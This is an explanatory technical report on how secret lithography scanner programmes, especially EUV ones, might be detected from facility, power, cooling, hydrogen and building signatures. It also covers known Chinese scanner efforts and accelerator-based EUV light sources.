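# Facility and power signatures of clandestine lithography tool development

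## What it means to build a lithography machine in secret

Lithography is the chipmaking step in which a machine called a scanner uses light to print circuit patterns onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns on advanced chips, including those that run AI systems, require scanners that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. One Dutch company, ASML, makes every EUV scanner in commercial use. Governments that wanted to limit the world's output of advanced chips could therefore count scanners instead of chips, mostly by using ASML's records. Those records would not include a scanner that someone else built without reporting it.

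Finding such a machine would mean looking for evidence outside the building, such as an unusual roofline, a planning application, a new power line or warm exhaust air. The amount of evidence depends on the scanner's parts and how far the programme has progressed.

### How a scanner works

*What EUV lithography is*, a primer from TRUMPF, the German maker of the lasers in ASML's machines, describes a scanner as essentially a projection system. Light falls on a mask, or reticle, that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip. Optics shrink the image and project it onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. A moving stage carries the wafer so the machine can expose one small field after another. Chemical treatment and etching turn the image into physical lines, and the chipmaker repeats the cycle for the next layer.

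The older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, typically at a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Immersion DUV keeps that wavelength and adds a thin film of purified water between lens and wafer. Lee (2026), in *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, explains that the water focuses the light more tightly and so allows smaller patterns. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, about a fourteenth as long. A standard formula in optics, the Rayleigh criterion, gives the effect of each change:

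smallest half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Half-pitch is half the distance from one printed line to the next. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can handle. It cannot exceed 1 in air, but immersion DUV uses water to reach about 1.35. ASML's standard EUV scanners have a numerical aperture of only 0.33, but they can print finer lines because their wavelength is much shorter. The factor k₁ depends on the process and cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure, so the smallest half-pitch one exposure can print is about 36 nm for immersion DUV (0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35) and about 10 nm for EUV (0.25 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33).

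Chipmakers can make smaller features with DUV by exposing the same layer several times, a technique called multipatterning. Low, Turner and Dean (2026) say in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* that this can take DUV as far as the 7 nm node (node names are generation labels and no longer measure anything on the chip). The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC now produces at 2 nm. Each extra exposure also increases the chance of misalignment and defective chips.

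Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the whole machine needs a different design. ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* describes using ultrasmooth mirrors in place of lenses, each with over 100 layers of material, inside a vacuum chamber. According to ZEISS, the German company that makes the optics, the complete optical system is about 1.5 metres high, weighs about 3.5 tons and has more than 35,000 parts.

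Then there is the problem of making the light at all. ASML's scanners have a laser-produced plasma source, and ASML gives the sequence. A generator shoots droplets of molten tin at 70 metres per second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a pancake, and a stronger pulse vaporises the pancake into a plasma, a gas of charged particles, which emits EUV light. This happens 50,000 times a second, so the droplets must follow one another about 1.4 millimetres apart. ZEISS calls the laser the most powerful pulsed industrial laser in the world, with ten times the power of the systems that cut steel. (A particle accelerator could in principle supply the light instead, for example an electron storage ring running in a mode called steady-state microbunching.)

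ASML's *EUV lithography systems* lists the source, optics, vacuum chamber, reticle, wafer stage and a wafer handler, which moves wafers in and out, among the parts of an EUV machine. According to the same page, ASML spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years. Low and colleagues count over 100,000 components in each machine and 5,100 suppliers to ASML.

The laser is probably the most useful of these parts to an outside observer because it uses a lot of electricity, nearly all of which becomes heat. The optics are less useful because, although they are extremely hard to make, a column of mirrors no more than about 1.4 metres tall does not need a conspicuous building.

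### Why ASML's records would miss it

No agreement in force caps scanners or advanced chips, and building a scanner domestically breaks no treaty. Existing export controls restrict sellers but do not forbid a Chinese company from developing its own scanner. Under American pressure, the Netherlands blocked the sale of an EUV machine to China in 2019, and according to Low and colleagues, none has entered the country since. A scanner could be "undeclared" only under a future agreement to keep count of scanners. A company that publishes nothing about its scanners today is not withholding anything it has promised to report.

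If governments agreed on a cap, it would rely on delivery records and service data. ASML's *Our products* describes EUV technology as "unique to ASML", so the company's delivery records would give the number of EUV scanners and the customer for each. Service data would help establish whether a delivered machine still runs, and where, because scanners wear out parts. Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner* reports that the collector mirror, which gathers light from the plasma, typically lasts well over a year in today's ASML sources before engineers must swap it for a clean one. If an owner claimed to have scrapped a scanner but kept ordering mirrors for it, the orders would cast doubt on the claim.

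A home-built scanner does not appear in ASML's records, because ASML did not ship it, does not send technicians to it and supplies no mirrors for it. ASML has delivered no EUV scanners to China. Even if its accounts were completely accurate, a count based on them would stay at zero however many machines a domestic builder installed there.

Immersion DUV is an early example of the limits of sales records. Low and colleagues put ASML's share of that market at 98.7%, and they cite imports of about 180 DUV machines of all types into China between 2021 and 2024. Sellers' records cover those imports, but not the machines that a Chinese manufacturer has now reportedly begun to make.

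### The stages of a programme

A programme would pass through roughly five stages, though a well-funded one would run several at once, perhaps in different cities.

| Stage | Work at this stage | Traces it could leave |
|---|---|---|
| Component laboratory | Teams build and test mirrors, lasers and wafer stages separately | Job advertisements, patents and equipment orders, with little to see from outside |
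| Source test stand | An EUV light source runs without a complete scanner | A power supply and cooling plant too large for the building; for an accelerator, a distinctive hall and radiation-safety filings |
| Integrated prototype | One complete machine prints test wafers | A high cleanroom with a vibration-resistant floor, heavy deliveries, tighter security |
| Assembly hall | Technicians put together and test one scanner after another | New cleanroom construction, building and environmental permits, regular outgoing crates |
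| Installation in a fab | A chip factory takes delivery, tests the scanner and starts production | Heavy transport and a rise in electricity use, both at an already busy factory |

These stages do not matter equally to a cap. A test stand makes no chips and a lone prototype makes very few, so missing either would leave the count of productive scanners almost right, but finding them would give early warning. Low and colleagues note that ASML shipped tools that could be called pre-commercial from 2006, and commercial production with its EUV machines began only in 2019. A follower can learn from ASML's path and may need less than those thirteen years, but observers would probably still have years to find a programme before it changed the supply of chips. For much of that time, however, the programme may consist of a few machines in a few buildings. It would be easier to detect once it needed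 a large assembly hall, but by then less warning time would remain.

### Known work outside ASML

China's effort has gone furthest in immersion DUV. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters report of 29 July, named the state-owned Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group as the manufacturer. The news outlet The Information had reported a plan for about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. A day after the Reuters report, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) described the first five as already delivered. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, compared five machines a year with ASML's 130. Huawei coordinates the DUV effort, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Stanciuc (2026) in *China's answer to ASML runs on German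 lenses*; the flagship machine has projection lenses from Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reported that the older toolmaker Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) showed new lithography systems in November and claimed that over 90% of the key components in those for wafer fabrication came from Chinese sources.

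EUV is well behind. Huawei's Richard Yu told foreign journalists on 29 September that China is developing EUV machines but still relies on DUV for now. Huawei released the remarks on 6 October, according to IT之家's *余承东：EUV光刻机是制造先进芯片的关键，国内目前正在研发* (2026), and WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) noted that they gave no timetable. In the same month, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex unveiled a 15-watt EUV light source, which Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, put three to five years from mass production. Reuters had already reported in December 2025 that there was a prototype of a whole EUV machine in Shenzhen.

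The existence of a Chinese EUV programme is no secret, but an outsider tracking it would lack the addresses of its sites, the stage each has reached and the number of machines. Aishengna suggests how long such details can stay hidden even when there is no agreement to evade. Two state-owned shareholders set up the company in August 2023 with registered capital of seven billion yuan. It has no website and has disclosed nothing about its operations. Almost three years later, Reuters identified it as the manufacturer, citing an unnamed person familiar with the matter. Reuters also used corporate and recruitment records to establish that Aishengna shares a Shanghai address with Yuliangsheng, a start-up that had begun testing a DUV prototype in 2025. It cited no satellite images or electricity data.

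Public announcements can also mislead by overstating progress. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, said that China may publicise prototypes partly to press the United States and its allies to relax export controls. Ahn recalled an earlier Chinese claim to have developed a DUV machine that used argon fluoride laser light, but had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. Evidence from a site could in principle help to distinguish a working scanner from one that has only been claimed.

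### Signatures, errors and electricity

A signature is an observable trace of an activity, such as the shape of a building, a power connection or waste heat. Few signatures are unique to one activity, so an innocent site can show the sign an observer is looking for and cause a false alarm. A missed detection happens when the observer overlooks a real scanner site, either because it gives off no sign or because nobody recognises the sign.

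If analysts flag every large new cleanroom, they will include makers of displays, medicines and ordinary chips, and still miss a prototype installed in an old factory. Also requiring a large power connection would exclude some of the medicine makers, but it would also exclude a scanner developer that shares a connection with the plant next door. Stricter rules like this reduce false alarms but increase missed detections. To reduce both, analysts need a sign that scanner sites usually show and other sites rarely do.

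Power, which engineers also call load, is the rate at which a machine uses electricity at a given moment, measured in kilowatts or megawatts (MW). Energy is the amount of electricity it uses over a period, measured in megawatt-hours (MWh). Suppose a source test stand draws 1 MW while running. It would use 2 MWh a day, or 60 MWh in a 30-day month, if it ran for two hours a day, and 24 MWh a day, or 720 MWh a month, if it ran around the clock.

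The stand needs a cable and a transformer that can carry the full megawatt whether it runs all day or for only two hours, so an application for a grid connection could look the same in either case. The monthly electricity bills would differ by a factor of twelve, and someone who had only the smaller bill might take the site for a workshop with a steady load of 83 kilowatts. Thermal infrared imagery, which records the heat that surfaces give off, might show little sign of the stand if the satellite passed over during the other twenty-two hours.

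## What scanner assembly halls and light source test stands need

One finished EUV scanner uses more power than that hypothetical test stand. ASML's annual report (2025) lists 1.26 MW for its current standard model, the NXE:3800E, and 1.37 MW for the EXE:5000A, a "High-NA" machine with a numerical aperture of 0.55 instead of 0.33. Immersion DUV scanners need only 0.15 to 0.17 MW. ASML's test method converts cooling water and gas flows into equivalent electricity, so the cables to the machine carry somewhat less. *Shining brighter* (van Gerven, 2025) reports a similar figure from the consultancy TechInsights of up to 10.2 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year per EUV scanner, or an average of 1.16 MW.

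High power draw is mainly a sign of EUV work. Two immersion scanners under test would draw about a third of a megawatt, less than many ordinary workshops. An EUV machine needs over seven times as much power as an immersion machine, and its light source uses the largest share.

### From the wall socket to the wafer

A laser-produced plasma source loses most of the remaining energy at each step, from the carbon dioxide laser to the tin plasma to the collector mirror.

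ASML found that switching off the drive laser for short intervals immediately cuts a scanner's power consumption by about 400 kW, and customers' tests confirmed this. The laser probably uses more than that, because the turbines that circulate its gas keep running while it is off. A specialist writing for EUV Litho, a website on the technology, toured the Veldhoven factory in 2019 and expected the lasers there to supply about 20 kW of light.

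In the next step, tin hit by this kind of laser typically converts 5% of the laser light into EUV of the right wavelength. The source then delivers the EUV to the scanner. EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026) gives ASML's figure of 250 watts for the source that supported volume production in 2018. Inside the scanner, each EUV mirror reflects about 70% of the light at best, so eleven reflections in a row, counting the mask, leave about 2%.

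| Point in the chain | Power left | Share passed on by this step |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity into the drive laser | 400 kW or more | – |
| Laser light | about 20 kW | 5% or less |
| EUV given off by the tin plasma | about 1 kW | about 5% (assumed) |
| EUV delivered to the scanner | 250 W | about 25% (what the other figures imply) |
| EUV reaching the wafer during exposure | about 5 W | about 2% |

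These numbers come from different machines and years, and one is a visitor's guess, so the middle rows could easily be wrong by a factor of two. ASML's own data provide a check on the whole chain without guesswork. The NXE:3800E uses 5.5 kilowatt-hours, or about 20 million joules, for each pass of a wafer. The test dose is 30 millijoules per square centimetre, so a 300-millimetre wafer, with an area of 707 square centimetres, receives about 21 joules. Roughly one millionth of the energy therefore reaches the wafer as EUV light. Nearly all the rest becomes heat that must be removed from the building.

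An EUV source is conspicuous because of this waste, but future sources may waste less. Van Gerven describes a four-year, $12 million project, led by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, to test a new type of drive laser that could make the source about ten times as efficient. If it worked, the 400 kW in the top row would fall to about 40 kW, and a full-power test stand could run on a modest workshop's electrical supply. Analysts who base a power threshold on today's ASML machines should expect to lower it.

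### Cooling water, hydrogen and exhaust

Water carries most of the heat away. To remove 1 MW with water that warms by 10°C, pumps must move about 24 litres a second. The water circulates in a closed loop, so an outside observer sees only the equipment that passes the heat to the air, usually chillers or a cooling tower on the roof or in a yard. A large office block needs about 1 MW of cooling in summer, so a plant of that size stands out only if the building is small or has no other reason for cooling, or if the plant runs hard in winter.

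Hydrogen is a less common requirement. EUV machines use a strong flow of it at low pressure to keep particles from settling on the mirrors, as imec's *Edwards new hydrogen recovery system reduces costs, risks and environmental impact* explains. According to Semiconductor Digest's *EUV lithography adds to increasing hydrogen demand at leading-edge fabs*, one EUV tool needs hundreds of standard litres a minute, 100 to 1,000 times as much as other hydrogen-using tools in a fab. At 500 litres a minute, a machine running around the clock would use 720 cubic metres a day, or about 65 kilograms. That would empty about 80 ordinary gas cylinders, so the site would need a storage tank or regular visits from a trailer carrying high-pressure tubes. Both are kept outdoors for safety, where they are visible from above.

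Short running hours and recycling would both make hydrogen deliveries less noticeable. A test stand that runs for two hours a day would need only six or seven cylinders, which a van can bring. Edwards, a British maker of vacuum equipment, notes that far more hydrogen flows through the source than through the rest of the scanner, and that it stays fairly pure, so a recovery unit can clean it and send it back. ASML expects such units to recover 80% of the gas, so a machine running all day would need 13 kilograms of fresh hydrogen, or about 16 cylinders. Glassworks, metal plants and ordinary chip factories also receive hydrogen, so even a large tank would not identify a scanner site by itself.

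Unrecovered hydrogen goes to exhaust treatment, which dilutes or destroys it before release. Edwards sells a current EUV unit that combines pumps, exhaust handling and hydrogen dilution in one block less than two metres high. It stands in the sub-fab, the service floor below the cleanroom. Little more than a vent pipe may be visible outside. But managing hydrogen takes more than 20% of an EUV machine's energy, or over 250 kW for the standard model.

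Immersion scanners have no EUV mirrors to protect, so they do not need this hydrogen supply. A hydrogen tank beside a suspected DUV assembly hall would need another explanation.

### The building itself

A scanner has to align each layer of a chip with the one below to within a few nanometres, and a passing lorry can shake a floor by more than that, so the foundations have to be heavy. According to Innovation Origins' *ASML puts 25 kilometres of piles under new cleanroom*, builders drove 1,500 piles with a combined length of about 25 kilometres for the hall that ASML opened in Veldhoven in 2015, then laid 3,000 tonnes of steel and 15,000 cubic metres of concrete. At eight cubic metres a load, the concrete alone would take nearly 1,900 lorry trips.

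Piling rigs and a dense grid of pile heads are easy to see from above, but only for a few months, until the slab covers the piles. Once the hall is finished, its foundations are hidden. The amount of piling also depends on the ground, so a site on rock might need very little. For a single prototype, a builder could cut an opening in the floor of an existing factory and pour a separate concrete block for the machine, and nobody outside would see the work.

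Height is easier to observe afterwards. Flaherty reports in *Power is next challenge for EUV lithography* that EUV equipment is so much taller to house than older tools that chipmakers tend to put it in new buildings. The visitor from EUV Litho saw halls with higher ceilings going up at Veldhoven in 2019 because High-NA machines would not fit in the existing assembly rooms. For example, a working room 7 metres high, with 4 metres of service floor below and 3 metres for fans and filters above, makes a building 14 metres tall. That is as tall as a four-storey office and no taller than many warehouses. A shadow in a satellite image would give the height fairly well, but tall industrial buildings are common, so the measurement would only rule out sites that are too low. Even that would be uncertain, because an owner can sometimes raise the ceiling inside an old building or dig out the floor.

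The lifting equipment is ordinary. A complete EUV scanner from 2015 weighed almost 100 tonnes, but technicians assembled it from modules. Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* puts High-NA projection optics at about 12 tonnes, roughly seven times the weight of the standard kind. An overhead crane for 15 or 20 tonnes could lift these optics, and thousands of machine shops have one. The only outward trace of the crane is the height it takes up. TMTPost's *厚度决定速度* puts the drive laser at more than 17 tonnes, and the EUV Litho visitor found the lasers much larger than the scanners they served. The lasers can stand on another floor, which saves cleanroom space but adds a storey or a basement to the building.

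Assembly halls and test stands also need clean air, because dust on a mirror or mask ruins the image. Fans push air continuously through ceiling filters. In a hall of 1,000 square metres, with filters over a quarter of the ceiling and air leaving them at 0.4 metres a second, the fans move 100 cubic metres a second. At a typical pressure loss, that takes roughly 60 kW, or a twentieth of what one running EUV scanner needs. Nearly all of this air recirculates inside the building, so the visible equipment is the units that bring in and condition fresh air, usually on the roof, with wide ducts and chillers beside them. These units are good evidence of a cleanroom, but they reveal little about what is inside.

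A hall with a heavy slab, a high roof, clean air and a few megawatts of power is unusual, but it could also be used to test satellites.

### The declared sites as yardsticks

ASML assembles the vast majority of its lithography machines in Veldhoven, according to its tax report. Arcadis, an engineering firm that worked on the site, describes a complex that has grown in stages since 1996 and includes cleanrooms, warehouses, offices and a parking garage. Most of the site is offices and storage, so its whole outline would be a poor template for identifying an assembly hall.

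The same caution applies to ASML's second campus, near Eindhoven Airport. ASML (2026) announced in September that the campus would eventually span about 350,000 square metres, with room for 20,000 workplaces. Sterling, in *ASML breaks ground on new manufacturing facilities in major expansion*, gives the land area as about 35 hectares, which equals 350,000 square metres. ASML's figure therefore appears to be the area of the plot and is little guide to the floor area of any hall. The first phase, due in 2029, combines a cleanroom with offices and logistics.

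Output at Veldhoven has grown quickly. The 2019 visitor found a team finishing almost two EUV scanners a month, or about 24 a year. Tom's Hardware reports a capacity of roughly 65 standard EUV systems in 2026, with plans to increase it by about 30% in 2027.

ASML does not report electricity use by site, but it does report, by region, the renewable energy certificates that cover its purchases. In 2025 it used European certificates for 351 GWh and American ones for 117 GWh, equivalent to average loads of 40 MW and 13 MW. ASML's *TCFD Report*, a set of climate disclosures, lists its largest manufacturing sites as Veldhoven and Berlin in Europe, and San Diego and Wilton in the United States. Cymer, the light source maker that ASML bought in 2013, is based in San Diego, and the Wilton site, in Connecticut, makes scanner modules. Veldhoven's average load is therefore probably somewhat below 40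 MW, and San Diego and Wilton together use no more than about 13 MW.

Only part of this electricity goes into running new scanners. If each of 65 EUV machines ran at its full 1.26 MW for four weeks before delivery, they would use 55 GWh in total, less than a sixth of the European figure. The four weeks are an assumption, and the comparison sets 2026 output against 2025 electricity use. The rest would serve cleanrooms, DUV machines, research and offices. A small secret programme would have far less of this surrounding activity, so it would use much less electricity than a scaled-down Veldhoven, but a larger share of its load would rise and fall with the light source.

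Much of the work of building ASML's scanners takes place away from the assembly hall, at Zeiss. Its plants in Oberkochen and Wetzlar are the only places that can build the scanners' optical columns. According to Tom's Hardware, Oberkochen is adding around 25,000 square metres of production and related space, and staff moved into the first new building four years after the groundbreaking in 2022. ASML's planned increase for 2027 is about 20 machines a year. If the whole addition served only those machines, it would be 1,250 square metres for each extra scanner built per year. The true figure must be lower, because the same space also serves High-NA and DUV optics and growth after 2027. The estimate still suggests that making the optics may take more floor space than assembling the scanner.

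The optics plant also contains some very large equipment. To check High-NA mirrors, Zeiss uses a vacuum chamber that measures 5 by 10 metres and weighs more than 150 tonnes, 1.5 times as much as a whole EUV scanner from 2015. A rival starting with smaller mirrors would not need a chamber that large, but the small size of the finished column would still be a poor guide to the size of the plant that made it.

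For TRUMPF, the best yardstick is the laser itself. Any maker of lasers of this class has to run each one at full power before delivery, which takes 400 kW or more. A laser factory could therefore have the same electrical load as an EUV test stand without any tin, vacuum or EUV on site. It could also pass as a maker of metal-cutting lasers, TRUMPF's main business.

### Hall area for each scanner built per year

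A hall needs one assembly or test position for each machine in progress. The number in progress equals the number finished per year multiplied by the time each one spends in the hall, in years. ASML told reporters that it is cutting its build cycle from around 22 weeks to 15 or 16. At 65 machines a year and 22 weeks each, about 28 are in progress at once.

The area of each position has to be assumed, and a reasonable guess is 400 square metres. Half of that is for the scanner, its laser and pumps, and space for technicians to work around them. The other half is for module preparation, storage, aisles and changing rooms. The total could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. It excludes offices, the service floor and space for making optics, lasers and other parts.

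| Case | Machines per year | Weeks per machine | Positions | Hall area | Area per yearly scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML, 2026, older cycle | 65 | 22 | 28 | 11,000 m² | 170 m² |
| ASML, 2027, shorter cycle | 85 | 15.5 | 25 | 10,000 m² | 120 m² |
| Newcomer | 5 | 80 | 8 | 3,100 m² | 600 m² |

The newcomer's 80 weeks are based on ASML's early experience with EUV. In 2015, when ASML's EUV machines were still immature, Innovation Origins reported that each one took a few weeks to build and about a year and a half to adjust. A company making its first EUV scanners would probably face similar delays. It would need five times as much hall space per machine as ASML will in 2027, simply because each machine would stay there longer.

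Assembling five scanners a year would still need only about 3,100 square metres, less than half a football pitch. A building that size would show up in a satellite image but be hard to distinguish from the other industrial buildings in a Chinese city. If only two of its eight positions ran at full power at once, the scanners would draw about 2.5 MW, not counting the power for the cleanroom and offices.

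The first two rows show why it is hard to estimate output from roof area. ASML could raise production by 30% in slightly less space, just by working faster. A secret builder could do the same, and its tenth machine might come out of a hall that analysts had sized for two or three. Hall area gives a rough limit on output at a given level of skill, but outsiders can't see how skilled the builder is. Builders can also have modules completed in other cities, which shrinks the final hall but increases road deliveries.

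### Small rigs and where the laboratory stops being enough

The figures so far describe full-power machines or the halls that make them, but early EUV research needed much less. Around 2000, three American national laboratories built the Engineering Test Stand, a complete experimental EUV scanner, at Sandia's site in Livermore, California, with funding from chipmakers led by Intel. Its laser struck xenon instead of tin and eventually reached an output of roughly 1.5 kW, and its optics had a numerical aperture of only 0.1. It printed full-size chip fields with features of around 100 nm, but far too slowly for a factory. The machine stood in a laboratory cleanroom, and its laser was less than a tenth as powerful as those of the 2019 factory machines. A team could therefore prove that its source, mirrors and stages work together without a conspicuous building.

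The source that Langdao Silex showed in Shanghai in October 2026 belongs to the same class. The company's product page, as EconoTimes summarised it, lists the FlintNano, with a 1,000-watt drive laser, more than 15 watts of EUV and over 100 hours of continuous operation. Nobody has confirmed that this was the unit on display. If its laser is as inefficient as the large carbon dioxide ones, it would draw about 20 kW from the wall, as much as one electric car charger. Pumps and cooling might double that. Langdao showed its prototype at an industrial fair, which it could not have done with a 17-tonne laser and its supporting equipment.

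A scanner may also receive less than the full 15 watts. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026) gives the conversion efficiency as more than 2%. At that efficiency, a 1,000-watt laser would produce a little over 20 watts of EUV at the plasma, and 15 watts would be nearly three quarters of that. In the ASML calculation above, only about a quarter gets past the collector and into the scanner. Either Langdao's real conversion efficiency is well above 2%, or it measured the 15 watts close to the plasma, in which case a scanner might receive about 5 watts. The product page does not say where the company took the measurement.

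Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* traces Langdao, founded in 2024, to a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University. According to TMTPost, the company could buy collector mirrors, vacuum systems and pumps from existing Chinese suppliers. This matters for anyone looking for a site, because none of those suppliers would have needed a new building for a single prototype.

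Langdao's listed figures imply 15 watts of EUV per kilowatt of laser light, so scaling up to a 250-watt source at the same ratio would take about 17 kW of laser light. That is close to the visitor's guess for ASML's lasers, and at their efficiency it would require at least 350 kW of electricity. HardverFokusz.hu reports that Langdao is already working on a high-power model, the FlintMicro, and has got past the proof of principle. ASML had a 500-watt prototype by 2022 and, according to its *Our business strategy*, demonstrated 1,000 watts in April 2025.

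Two thresholds therefore separate a laboratory from a special building, one for power and one for the number of machines.

- Work on separate components and on sources of a few tens of watts fits in an ordinary university or company laboratory. A total load of perhaps 50 kW and a few gas cylinders would disappear among the other equipment. The exceptions are the test chambers for very large mirrors and the full-power testing of drive lasers.
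- A source test stand at production power needs about a megawatt of supply and matching cooling, and a hydrogen store if it runs all day. An existing factory can provide these after some work on its electrical and cooling plant. The building does not need an unusual shape. (An accelerator source would, because the path of the electrons dictates the layout.)
- One complete prototype needs the same services, plus a cleanroom, a quiet floor and enough height. Retrofitting an old industrial building is possible and would hide most of the evidence, at the price of a slower and probably less stable machine.
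- Regular production of several EUV scanners a year almost forces the builder to put up or completely rebuild a hall. Eight quiet, clean, high positions side by side, with several megawatts of power and cooling, are not something that an ordinary factory has to spare.

An immersion DUV programme would face only the second of these limits. Its machines also need clean, stable halls, but they need only a tenth to a seventh of the power and no large hydrogen supply, so every stage before series production could take place in rented industrial space.

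For EUV, constructing a special building would give the longest warning. ASML's Eindhoven campus will take about three years from groundbreaking to its first phase, and Zeiss needed four years at Oberkochen. Chinese builders often work faster, and a hall of 3,100 square metres is a much smaller job, but the piling, cranes and chiller deliveries would probably be visible for months before the first scanner was assembled there.

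## Accelerators as EUV light sources and how visible they would be

An electron accelerator can produce EUV light without molten tin. Electrons moving at nearly the speed of light give off light when a magnet bends their path, and suitable magnets can concentrate that light at 13.5 nm. Research groups in China and Japan have designed lithography sources that work this way, and an American company has won public funding to build a prototype. Any such machine needs radiation shielding and a building tens or hundreds of metres long, so it should be easier to find than a plasma source in an old factory. The difference would range from slight to large across the published designs.

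### Why ordinary rings give only watts

*Steady-state micro-bunching accelerator light source*, a 2022 review by Tang and Deng from Tsinghua University in Beijing, dates the discovery of this light, known as synchrotron radiation, to 1947. In a modern facility, a linear accelerator, or linac, speeds up electrons and injects them into a storage ring. The electrons lose some energy as light on every lap, and a radio-frequency cavity, a metal chamber filled with radio waves, restores it. Pipes called beamlines carry the light to the instruments.

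To get light of one chosen wavelength, builders put an undulator in the ring. This is a row of magnets with alternating poles that shakes the electrons from side to side. Its output follows a simple formula:

wavelength = undulator period × (1 + K²/2) ÷ (2γ²)

K depends on the strength and spacing of the magnets, and γ is the electron's energy divided by its energy at rest, 0.511 MeV. (One MeV, a million electronvolts, is the energy an electron gains from a million volts.) Tang and Deng give an example with 400 MeV electrons, a period of 1 cm and a K of 1.14, for which γ is 783 and the wavelength is 13.5 nm. Rings that make hard X-rays run at several GeV (thousands of MeV). Electrons with less energy are easier to steer, so a ring for EUV can be fairly small.

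An ordinary storage ring produces far less EUV power than a production lithography source. *A synchrotron-based kilowatt-level radiation source for EUV lithography* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) puts the ring's EUV output at "only several watts", even with a very high current and long undulators. ASML's production source delivered 250 watts in 2018.

Electrons in an ordinary ring travel in bunches a few millimetres to a centimetre long. Even one millimetre is about 74,000 EUV wavelengths. The electrons therefore emit their waves at random points in the cycle, and the waves mostly cancel, so a thousand electrons give only a thousand times the power of one. If the same electrons sat within a fraction of a wavelength of each other, their waves would line up. A thousand aligned waves make a field a thousand times as strong, and power goes with the square of the field, so the output would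 be a million times that of one electron. Physicists call this crowding microbunching. Tang and Deng give the general rule:

power = P₁ × [N + N(N − 1)b²]

Here P₁ is the power from a single electron, N is the number of electrons in the bunch, and b is the bunching factor, which runs from 0 for a long smooth bunch to 1 for a bunch much shorter than the wavelength.

In the review's main example, a current of 1 ampere puts about 22,000 electrons in each 3 nm microbunch. For a bell-shaped bunch of that length, b² is about 0.14, so the electrons give roughly 3,100 times as much light as they would independently. This estimate ignores the width of the beam, which would lower the figure. If the bunches were 6 nm long, the electrons would give only about nine times as much light.

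### The Berlin experiments

The radio waves in an ordinary storage ring are about a metre long and hold the electrons in correspondingly long bunches. In 2010 Daniel Ratner and Alexander Chao proposed steady-state microbunching (SSMB), which bunches the electrons with a laser, whose waves are about a million times shorter. The laser and electrons meet in an undulator, where each electron gains or loses a little energy depending on where in the laser wave it arrives. Electrons with different energies then take slightly different times to go round the ring, so they gather into microbunches one laser wavelength apart. The microbunches last if the laser renews the pattern on every lap.

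A team from Tsinghua and two German institutes tested the first step at the Metrology Light Source in Berlin and published the result in *Nature* in 2021. *High-Power SSMB-EUV Source Development at Tsinghua University*, a set of conference slides (Deng, 2022), describes the ring as 48 metres around, with 250 MeV electrons. The team fired a single 1,064 nm laser pulse at a train of about 20 electron bunches. The pulse was long enough to hit only about five of them, which left the others for comparison. One lap later, those five shone more brightly than the others.

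Two checks supported microbunching as the cause. The extra light passed through a narrow colour filter that blocked the ordinary undulator light, and its power rose with the square of the charge in the bunch. Deng, the lead experimenter, adds in the dissertation *Theoretical and Experimental Studies on Steady-state Microbunching* (2022) that the microbunches survived for several laps. But the laser acted only once, so the experiment did not show a steady state. Deng expects one when a laser acts on every lap in step with the electrons. The light was also infrared, with a wavelength 79 times that of EUV.

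The second phase began in 2025 with a laser that fires 6.25 million times a second, once per lap. Kruschinski, Grossman and colleagues presented the first results in May 2026 in *Quasi-Steady-State Microbunching from Multi-Turn Laser Modulation at the Metrology Light Source*. They could not fire the laser and measure the undulator light at the same time, so they stopped the laser after a chosen number of laps and recorded the light on the next ones. The extra light peaked after three laser shots, dipped at about five and rose again at about eight. This is roughly the pattern expected if electrons swing back and forth inside individual microbunches. The extra light was still strong after 1,000 shots, which the team thinks may mean that the electrons had reached a quasi-steady state.

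The evidence for that is thin so far. After many shots, the light stayed well above the simulated level, and moving the first peak took about five times the predicted change in the ring's settings. The team also hasn't yet shown how the timing between the laser and the electrons affects the result.

This is a long way from a production source. A thousand laps of the Berlin ring take 160 microseconds, while a source in a fab would have to run all day. At the highest charge in the 2026 measurements, a train of 20 bunches amounts to a current of about 9 milliamperes, compared with 500 or more in the EUV designs. The light was still infrared. In *Small powerhouses for very special light*, an article from Adlershof, the Berlin science park where the ring stands, project manager Jörg Feikes compared SSMB with free-electron lasers, which took decades to get from first experiments to large working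 machines.

### Two Chinese ring designs

*Weak-Strong Steady-State Microbunching Accelerator Light Source* (Deng, Chao and colleagues, July 2026) presents Tsinghua's latest design, which addresses a problem with laser power. One earlier scheme could squeeze the bunches to a few nanometres, but it needed about a gigawatt of laser power, and the best optical cavities, which trap laser light between mirrors, hold about a megawatt.

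The new design keeps the electrons in looser microbunches, about 250 nm long, for most of the ring. Shortly before the EUV undulator, magnets stretch each microbunch, a laser imprints a pattern of energies on it, and more magnets turn that pattern into ripples 13.5 nm apart. After the undulator, the ring applies the same steps in reverse, so the electrons start each lap in nearly the same state. In theory, this yields 1 kW of EUV from a 600 MeV, 0.5 ampere beam.

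The reversal can never be perfect. The design allows each electron to end up about 0.14 nm out of place per pass, roughly the size of an atom. The ring removes the resulting disorder by making the electrons radiate in 52 metres of strong magnets called damping wigglers. These take 97 kW out of the beam, nearly a hundred times the useful EUV power.

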